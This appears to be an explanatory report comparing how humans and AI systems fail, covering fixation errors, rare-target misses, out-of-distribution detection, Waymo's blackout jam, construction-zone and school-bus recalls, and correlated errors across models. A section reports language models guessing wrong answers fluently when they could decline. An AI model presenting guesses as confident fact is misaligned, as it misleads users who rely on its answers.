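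In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues looked for sudden drops in recognition by cropping or blurring photographs step by step until most people could no longer identify the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) recounts that the last step, a barely visible change, reduced the share of people who recognised the object by 71 percentage points on average. For computer vision algorithms shown the same pairs of images, the drop was only 14 points. Ullman's team had chosen images exactly at the edge of human recognition. When other researchers used a machine to choose the images, the machine had the larger drop. Recognition can fail suddenly in both people and machines, and which shows the larger drop depends on how the test images are chosen.

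Human thinking can break down just as sharply. Kim and colleagues built their questions around the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar method stops people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-measuring puzzles. In one, people had to measure 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3. They could do this by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles that worked this way, Luchins asked for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The practised method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives the answer. Many people who had practised the long method failed to solve this puzzle, while almost everyone who hadn't practised it solved the puzzle easily.

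Expertise only partly protects people from overlooking unfamiliar solutions. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players positions that contained a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the shorter sequence only about as often as players roughly three standard deviations weaker did when the familiar one was absent. The very best players were less affected. Eye-tracking showed that players who said they were looking for a better solution kept looking at the squares relevant to the one they had already found.

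In an emergency, the same effect is called a *fixation error*, in which a person sticks to a diagnosis or plan even though the evidence now contradicts it. In 2005 Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went into an English hospital for a routine sinus operation. After she was anaesthetised, the doctors could not get enough oxygen into her lungs or insert a breathing tube. The accepted response is to open the airway through the front of the neck. Instead, three experienced consultants kept trying to insert the tube for about 20 minutes, although a nurse had fetched the equipment for the other procedure and told them it was there. Bromiley died 13 days later.

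The doctors probably remembered the right procedure, but they were absorbed in a task that nearly always succeeds and lost track of time. Simulations have reproduced this kind of error. Jenny Rudolph and colleagues gave trainee anaesthetists a simulated patient whose breathing tube had become blocked. Some settled on a more common explanation, such as an airway spasm, and kept treating it although the patient did not improve. Others did the opposite and jumped from one diagnosis to the next without properly testing any.

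Fixation fits the definition of brittleness well, because a modest change in the situation makes a competent response useless or harmful, while the person may look as capable as before. The airline pilots who abandoned a recently practised stall procedure when the stall surprised them also lost much of their skill at once. So did the Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested on familiar failures at unexpected moments. People decline gradually when they are tired or the light slowly fades, but they can fail as suddenly as a network when they misunderstand the situation.

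### Which failures an observer can predict

People and machines differ most in how predictable their errors are. According to an article from the United Nations University, people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and when they are tired or stressed, whereas AI systems make mistakes at random across all subjects and present them with complete confidence. Because people know how they fail, they have been able to build safeguards, such as marking the correct side of the body before surgery.

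Fixating on one problem and neglecting others is a familiar enough error that people can be trained to counter it, even though nobody can predict the particular accidents it will cause. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. Accidents like this one led airlines to train captains to ask whether their crew had doubts and junior crew members to voice them.

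Machines' errors do not closely match people's, but they need not be random, even when they look random to a person. Li and colleagues found error consistencies between people and models of 0 to 0.4. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, though models trained on both images and language came closest. In the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, networks with quite different designs tended to fail on the same pictures, so another network would have been a better predictor of those failures than a human observer.

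People and AI systems differ less in their confidence than the article suggests. Kim and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times, with trivial changes to the patient's age, and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. The models were consistently overconfident, although larger ones were less so. KataGo's 99 per cent is an extreme example of overconfidence. But the captain over Portland showed no visible doubt either, and people who are fixated are often the last to notice that they are.

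A supervisor who relies on intuition will therefore anticipate a machine's failures less well than a colleague's. Engineers can find some of these failures in advance by testing a network on many altered scenes, but the results apply only to the version tested. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, each new version of the Go program learned to beat the previous opponent, and the researchers then had to search for its weaknesses again.

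## Recognising that a situation is unfamiliar

People who fixate on a plan and networks that are confidently wrong both carry on as if the situation were familiar. They have to detect that it isn't before they can do something safer, such as slowing down or calling for help. Surprise alerts people to unfamiliar situations, though not reliably. Engineers have tried several ways to give machines an equivalent signal.

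### What surprise is for

*The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviewed the evidence for a theory of how surprise works. In this theory, an automatic process keeps comparing what a person perceives with what they believe about the situation. A large enough mismatch interrupts whatever the person is doing and draws their attention to the unexpected event. They can then look for its cause, decide whether to act, and revise the belief that failed. The review found support for most of these steps.

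Surprise interrupts action quickly. In the experiments in *Latency and duration of the action interruption in surprise* (Horstmann, 2006), people were tapping two keys alternately, about ten times a second, when new objects suddenly appeared on the screen. A signal to keep tapping appeared at the same moment, but 78 per cent of people stopped, on average after 214 milliseconds and for about one second. The number and variety of the objects affected the length of the pause, so people probably spent part of it working out what they were looking at.

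A second is a long time in an aerodynamic stall, but the delay is worth accepting if it leads to abandoning a plan that no longer fits. Reframing, which has to come next, takes much longer. The larger weakness of surprise is that it occurs only when something contradicts an expectation. In the Dutch experiment with varied practice, the airspeed indicator drifted slowly away from the true speed. Each reading differed little from the one before, so there was little to trigger surprise.

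### Why people miss rare things

An event also can't surprise people who don't notice it, and people are worse at noticing things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

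Radiologists show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the radiologists should have been at least as motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

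In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashcam clips a third of a second long and asked them to report any hazard that would need an immediate response, such as a braking car or an animal in the road.

| Share of clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| 4% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

In a further experiment with different participants, people missed 37 per cent of hazards when 10 per cent of clips contained a hazard, and 57 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Warning people about the effect and asking them to resist it made no significant difference.

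The false alarms in the table show that people demanded more evidence before reporting a hazard, though they could tell hazards from ordinary scenes about as well as before. In some ways this is sensible, because it reduced the total number of errors. Among 1,000 clips with 40 hazards, people made about 29 errors (16 misses and 13 false alarms). Had they kept the standard they used when hazards were common, they would have made about 90 (7 misses and 83 false alarms). The stricter standard caused nearly nine extra misses and avoided about 69 false alarms, or eight false alarms for each extra miss. It therefore does more harm than good whenever a miss is more than eight times as harmful as a false alarm, as it usually is on a road.

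*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It also found that people used a stricter standard for reporting a target when targets were rare, with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other things. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The effect was larger when people learned after every decision whether they were right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the average may be too high. In a road-hazard experiment without such feedback, Kosovicheva and colleagues found no significant effect of rarity.

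Feedback can't be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave no feedback and still found that people missed more of the rarer targets. Their 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls and were regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This may be partly because searching for a T more than a thousand times is very boring, but much real screening is also very boring.

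Even though its attention doesn't wander, a network trained on rare and common things in realistic proportions learns, as people do, to require more evidence for the rare ones, because this reduces its average error. Engineers can lower the network's threshold by changing one number, whereas telling people to lower theirs had little effect.

Airports therefore make threats seem more common than they are by inserting fake images of threats into X-rays of real luggage, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that adding known targets, with feedback, reduced misses in a laboratory search. But the benefit for each target depended on how often that target had been added, so the method is unlikely to help much with a threat nobody has thought of.

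People can overlook the rarest threats even on a list of known ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

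### Confidence far from the training data

Engineers call the machine version of the task *out-of-distribution detection*: flagging inputs that come from outside the training distribution. The simplest method uses the network's own confidence. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives each picture a cat score, a, and a dog score, b, and converts them into a probability:

confidence in "cat" = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

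The confidence is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 88 per cent if a is 2 points higher. The engineers choose a threshold and treat any picture with a lower confidence as unfamiliar.

A network's confidence can be high even when an input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of its answer as an input moves away from the training data in nearly any direction. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the score for each possible answer changes at a constant rate in any given direction. An input that keeps moving outward eventually stays in one region, so the gap between the scores grows roughly in proportion to the distance. With two possible answers, if the gap is 2 points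 at some distance, it will be about 6 at three times that distance, and the confidence will have risen from 88 to 99.8 per cent without any new evidence for the answer.

The proof doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness is limited and so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. But networks can also be overconfident about unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues reduced this problem by training networks to give every category the same probability when the picture was random noise. The networks then became less confident about some other unrelated images too, and classified normal ones about as well as before.

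A network's confidence can be low for a familiar input and high for an unfamiliar one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network may have low confidence about a blurred picture of a familiar animal, yet high confidence that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane has the feature that separates dogs from cats. Its confidence measures how much better one known category fits the picture than the others do, and its training did not require it to learn whether the picture belongs to any of them.

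### Distance and disagreement

A second method measures the distance between a new picture's *features*, the long list of numbers the network uses to represent it, and those of the training pictures. This works if the network has learned features that set the new thing apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance would reveal that pictures of dogs were new. The distance barely revealed this, because the network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats and gave them similar features.

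They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.537 on the dogs. In larger networks trained on a thousand categories, Li and colleagues found that using only the features most relevant to a particular kind of new image improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind were poor for others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar thing will be can't choose them in advance.

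A third method trains several networks separately and compares their answers. They should agree on familiar pictures because they learned from the same examples, but nothing in training forced them to agree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that a picture is unfamiliar. But networks that learned the same misleading feature will make the same mistakes, and Geirhos and colleagues found that even networks with quite different designs tend to fail on the same pictures.

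Detectors of this kind do well in tests where the unfamiliar images come from a different collection. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.91 to 0.97 for methods that combine the predictions of several networks trained on ten categories of small images. Photographs of house numbers were the easiest to detect, and pictures of other everyday objects were among the hardest. Li and colleagues' detector probably scored so much lower on dogs because their network was trained on only three categories, one of which looked very similar to dogs.

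No method of detecting unfamiliar inputs is best in every case. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared many detectors and found that their ranking depended on the network and on how much the new images differed from the training images. It proposes choosing a detector based on measurable properties of the network, which would at least not require examples of unfamiliar images.

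The tests themselves can also be flawed. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The researchers found that the supposedly unfamiliar type of document had been in the training data. When they removed it and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. They then checked 24 standard pairs of test collections and concluded that the usual way of building such tests does not cause this mistake.

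### False alarms when the unfamiliar is rare

Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of familiar ones. Among 10 million scenes:

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 99 |
| Familiar | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

Only 99 of 100,098 alarms are right, or about one in 1,000. In general, if r is the share of scenes that are unfamiliar, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f its rate of false alarms, then:

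share of alarms that are right = r × c ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

The result depends mostly on r and f, so even a perfect catch rate would barely improve it. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could give a false alarm in only about one in 100,000 familiar scenes.

The detectors described above fall far short of that. If a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to catching about 63 per cent of unfamiliar scenes at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000, the same detector would catch only about 5 per cent. Engineers therefore have to choose, as radiologists do without knowing it, between a strict threshold that misses most of the rare cases and a loose one that makes nearly every alarm false.

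How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does about it. If a car assessed one scene a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Passengers might not notice if the car eased off the accelerator each time, but they would not tolerate it stopping. Engineers can also require an alarm to persist over several seconds, which removes brief errors caused by glare or a noisy reading, but not errors with a lasting cause, such as an unusual but harmless lorry that stays in front of the car for a mile.

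### Checking the plan instead of the scene

Most unfamiliar things on a road are harmless. A car painted like a zebra may be unlike anything in the training data, but the right response is to drive normally. Asking whether the planned action is safe can therefore be more useful than asking whether the scene is new.

Waymo uses what it calls an independent onboard validation layer, a separate AI-based system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It is meant to block any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. If the driving software mistakes an overturned trailer for open road, the layer could still reject the path without identifying the trailer, because the laser scanner has measured something solid there.

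Such a check can fail if both systems rely on the same faulty reading, or if the danger isn't among the things it checks. Floodwater is difficult to catch because its surface is flat and no law of physics prevents a car from entering it, as the car in San Antonio did. In its public account of that failure, Waymo doesn't explain what part, if any, the layer played, and its description of the layer includes no figures for how often the layer steps in, rightly or wrongly.

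Waymo's maps provide another check, which is closer to human surprise. A detailed map shows what should be there, so the car's computer can devote more of its processing to what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. This helps with changes to the road itself, but not with unfamiliar behaviour by another driver.

### Language models that guess

A language model has a similar problem when somebody asks it for a fact it doesn't have. It can admit this or guess, and a guess usually reads just as fluently as a correct answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with a test called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share in which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

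guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". The table's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

| Model | Setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum effort | 59% |
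| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 4% |

These rates measure whether a model behaves differently when it has reached the limit of its knowledge, not what share of all its answers are wrong. Suppose that one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, while another answers 400 correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest (invented totals). The first gives 59 wrong answers and the second 66, although the first has a much higher guessing rate. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

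These figures don't explain why some models guess so much more often than others, but differences in training are a likely reason. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests encourage guessing by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer costs w points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right is high enough:

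p > w ÷ (1 + w)

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. By the same calculation, a strict standard is right for only some errors, and the developers have to decide how bad each error is.

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, so a low rate is only indirect evidence that a model can recognise unfamiliar situations. A model might decline to name an obscure chemist and still fail to flag that a patient's symptoms match no disease in its training data.

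### Stopping or asking for help

Once a system has detected that it can't handle a situation, it needs a *fallback*, an action to take when it can't continue as planned. A lift can stop and wait for an engineer. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so Garmin designed Autoland to land it. A car can usually stop safely beside a quiet kerb, but stopping on a railway crossing or in a fast lane is dangerous. Stopping can also be safe for the passengers but harmful to others, as when the car blocks a fire engine.

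The other common fallback is asking a person. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff, who answer them while the driving software stays in charge. This works well for rare events, because one person can look after many cars that seldom need help. But it depends on the cars not all needing help at once.

Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10 (these figures are also invented). Hardly any car has to wait. If requests rise to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait half an hour for an answer. Each waiting car may also be holding up traffic.

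### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Up to 130,000 customers were affected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' designers had planned for dark traffic signals. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its decision before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many requests arrived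 together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park where they could, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service a day later. Its account doesn't include how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings. There were also traffic problems that Waymo didn't cause. Police had to direct traffic by hand at major junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home.

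People driving that evening met the same dark signals but didn't have to ask permission to proceed. The robotaxis had mostly recognised the situation correctly and had a rule for it. Asking permission was an extra precaution, reasonable for one car at one broken signal but harmful for a fleet in a blackout. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed to another problem, shown in pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard if remote staff deal with each one separately.

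Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts. A single dark signal might be a fault in the signal or in the car's own perception, so a second opinion has some value. During a known power cut, dark signals are expected, and the car's interpretation of the scene is more likely to be correct. The car therefore has less reason to request confirmation when dark signals are common. The same reasoning about base rates explains why most alarms are false when unfamiliar scenes are rare. The fix depends on the cars being told about the power cut.

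Critics thought the incident revealed a more general weakness. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted in Insurance Journal, Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Cummings called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both wanted companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. More staff would help with a backlog of requests, but an earthquake could also cut the mobile network that carries them, leaving cars to manage without an answer.

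Another large disruption followed within seven months. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. Several ran out of charge and had to wait for crews to tow them away. The holiday crowds were easier to foresee than a substation fire, but the cars still had no good way out once the streets were full. Waiting in traffic drains the battery, and a car with an empty battery can't pull over even if a person tells it to.

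## Shared errors and shared fixes across copies of one system

In both San Francisco disruptions, many cars had the same difficulty at the same time. People learn separately, so they have different gaps in their knowledge and tend to make different mistakes. In Casner and colleagues' study, Boeing 747 pilots responded to unexpected failures in widely varying ways. Thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so they all have the same gaps in their abilities. A *common-cause failure* occurs when several units fail together because they share a flaw.

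### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose 1,000 drivers all meet the same rare event on the same day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling it. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail. If they are identical copies in identical conditions, they will all do the same thing, so there is a 1 per cent chance that the event takes a form their shared software can't handle and all 1,000 fail.

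| | Independent drivers | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | 4 to 16 failures | No failures |
| Chance that nobody fails | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that more than 30 fail | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 (all 1,000 fail) |

Failures that happen together may do more total harm than the same number of failures spread over many years, because a city can tow away 10 stranded cars in an evening but not 1,000.

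Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two drivers' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the typical spread around the average is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If 1,000 drivers each have a 1 per cent chance of failure and fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of drivers raises it to about 10, because a large group contains so many pairs. Human drivers' errors have some correlation too, since drivers see the same misleading sign or follow the car in front. Copies of one program also seldom meet exactly the same conditions. One car may approach a hazard in an empty lane and another behind a lorry, so one may fail while the other does not.

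### The construction-zone recall

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), estimates that 100 per cent of them had the defect. This means every system had the faulty software, though a car would not necessarily enter every construction zone it met.

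The filing gives two possible causes, which could also occur together. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, the software could have detected the cones and still driven between them.

The problem continued after the recall. The table also includes later events from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), two accounts of a further recall in November.

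| 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In one event on the 11th and five on the 19th, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software of all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June |
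| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Released another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped all freeway driving in the United States, after California had banned it there |

A shared flaw would produce clusters like the five events in one day and the seven cars in another. A closure that confuses one car can confuse the next to arrive, because every car in the fleet has learned the same things. Some human drivers would probably make the same mistake, but others would know better.

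Waymo said nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles across two generations of Waymo's driving system, so the differences between the generations were not enough to prevent the problem. Waymo was still developing the remedy when it announced the recall, as Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

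The June update may still have helped. Waymo's fleet had grown since the spring. Without knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the update, people outside the company can't calculate whether the cars entered a smaller share of them.

### What a shared fix is worth

Copying a system spreads corrections as well as flaws. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks in June, and no agency could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. As a crude but dependable fix, Waymo could also take every car off the freeways while its engineers looked for a cause.

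Suppose that the 1,000 drivers each meet the rare event once a year, spread evenly over the year. Independent human drivers with a 1 per cent failure rate will mishandle it about 10 times a year unless their training improves. If the drivers are identical copies of one system, there is a 99 per cent chance that the software handles the event every time. If it doesn't, nearly three cars a day will fail until engineers correct it. If the correction takes 30 days, there will be about 82 failures and none afterwards. The copies therefore average 1 per cent of 82, or about 0.8 failures in total, compared with 10 in a single year for the human drivers.

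Corrections sometimes fail. If each attempt takes 30 days and has an even chance of working, engineers will need two attempts on average. The expected number of failures doubles to about 1.6, which is still much lower than 10. So the copies can have fewer failures on average even if many corrections don't work, provided that somebody notices the failures and the events are spread out over time. In an earthquake, all 1,000 cars could meet the event within minutes and fail before an engineer had read the first report.

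Waymo's other recall in November is closer to the favourable case. After one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was in a collision. Because of that one collision, Waymo changed how its whole fleet responds to manual traffic control. It finished the update on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to know whether the change will work.

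### The school-bus recall

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of how this happened:

1. The software already included features to keep a car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles.
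2. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

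The fault appeared only when the new method for predicting traffic worked together with the old rule for getting out of a bus's way. Neither feature is bad on its own. The fault was a regression, and the fleet-wide update meant to improve the cars delivered it to all of them.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and wrote a correction, which reached all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, it would have driven about 16 million miles in the eight weeks from the first known case to the end of the update, or about 18 human lifetimes of driving. A human driver with the same bad habit could never repeat it over so many miles, but a software update couldn't correct it.

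Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, told Waymo in a letter of 20 November 2025 that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five of those cases came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some of those cars may not have received it yet.

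Later cases are harder to explain that way. Community Impact (2025) reported another citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had told the district that the problem was fixed. By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had updated every car. A query of this kind is a request for evidence, not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March, as *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026)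 also notes. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Why a first fix may not hold

A correction can work as intended and still leave a dangerous behaviour in place, because the behaviour can have several causes. A car may pass a school bus because its software treats the bus as an obstruction, because it doesn't recognise the signals, or because a remote assistant gives it the wrong answer. The construction-zone incidents also differed, with closure signs at a ramp in Phoenix and gaps between cones in California. A person who knows that workers may be on the road behind either the signs or the cones would treat both as versions of one situation. Waymo's software may not have done so, much as KataGo had to learn its defence against each new version of the ring almost separately.

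Testing a correction is also difficult when the event is rare. Suppose a fault causes one incident a week across a fleet, and a correction halves the rate. The chance of seeing no incidents in the next two weeks is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, so two weeks without an incident would be weak evidence that the fault is fixed. Ruling out the halved rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about six weeks without an incident, by the rule of three. A company that resumes normal service sooner is relying mainly on its simulator and its understanding of the cause.

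Waymo made engineering changes and restricted where its cars could go, but restrictions don't prevent every problem either. Two weeks after the flooded-road recall, the company had to suspend service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and further trouble with floodwater, according to SFist (2026).

These cases reduce the advantage that shared fixes give AI systems over people, but they don't remove it. Engineers can still distribute a fix quickly to every copy. But the quality of the fix depends on whether they have understood the fault, and having a fleet helps with that only by providing more examples of it.

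### Do different models make the same errors?

One remedy for common-cause failure is to use different systems. A city could license several companies' robotaxis, or a manufacturer could split its fleet between two driving programs. If each program ran half of the 1,000 cars and the programs failed independently, the chance of all 1,000 failing would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one program failing would nearly double, to about 2 in 100, so the city would have more frequent but smaller breakdowns. Engineers would also have two programs to correct and test.

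Alternatively, each car could carry two programs and continue only if both judged it safe. An error would then get through only if both programs made it. Let p be each program's chance of missing a danger, and β the share of its misses that come from a flaw common to both:

chance that both miss it = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If p is 1 per cent and the programs have no flaws in common, both miss the danger once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of their misses have a common cause, both miss it about once in 900. That is still far better than one program alone, but most of the benefit expected from two programs without common flaws is lost. The car would also stop whenever either program raised a false alarm.

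Research suggests that language models often share flaws. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), William Bradley examined models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model erred in some ways of its own, but the errors were systematically correlated across models, and Bradley could use them to sort the models into families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting two models as similar merely because both answer correctly. If a question has four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially correlated, and more so between models from the same developer or with the same basic design. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

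Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and good students would choose it too. But whether the agreement comes from the models' training or from misleading questions makes little difference to somebody who wants an independent check.

The link between accuracy and shared errors can make it hard to choose a pair of models. Suppose that two excellent models each miss 1 per cent of dangers, and that half of their misses are shared. They will both miss a danger about 0.5 per cent of the time. Two weaker models that each miss 3 per cent, but share only a twentieth of their misses, will both miss a danger about 0.15 per cent of the time. In this invented example, a buyer who picked the two models with the best test scores would get the less safe pair.

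These studies, from 2024 and 2025, tested language models on questions, so their results may not apply to current models or to driving. However, Geirhos and colleagues' image networks also shared many failures despite having different designs. Mixing models is likely to help most when they differ in training data and sensors as well as makers.

### Cross-checking in human crews

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. While one flies, the other monitors the instruments and is supposed to speak up if something looks wrong. If the flying pilot makes a serious error in 1 per cent of emergencies and the other pilot catches nine out of ten of those errors, only one emergency in 1,000 ends with an uncorrected error. If two copies of the same software received the same sensor readings, the second would not catch the first's mistakes because it would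 make them too.

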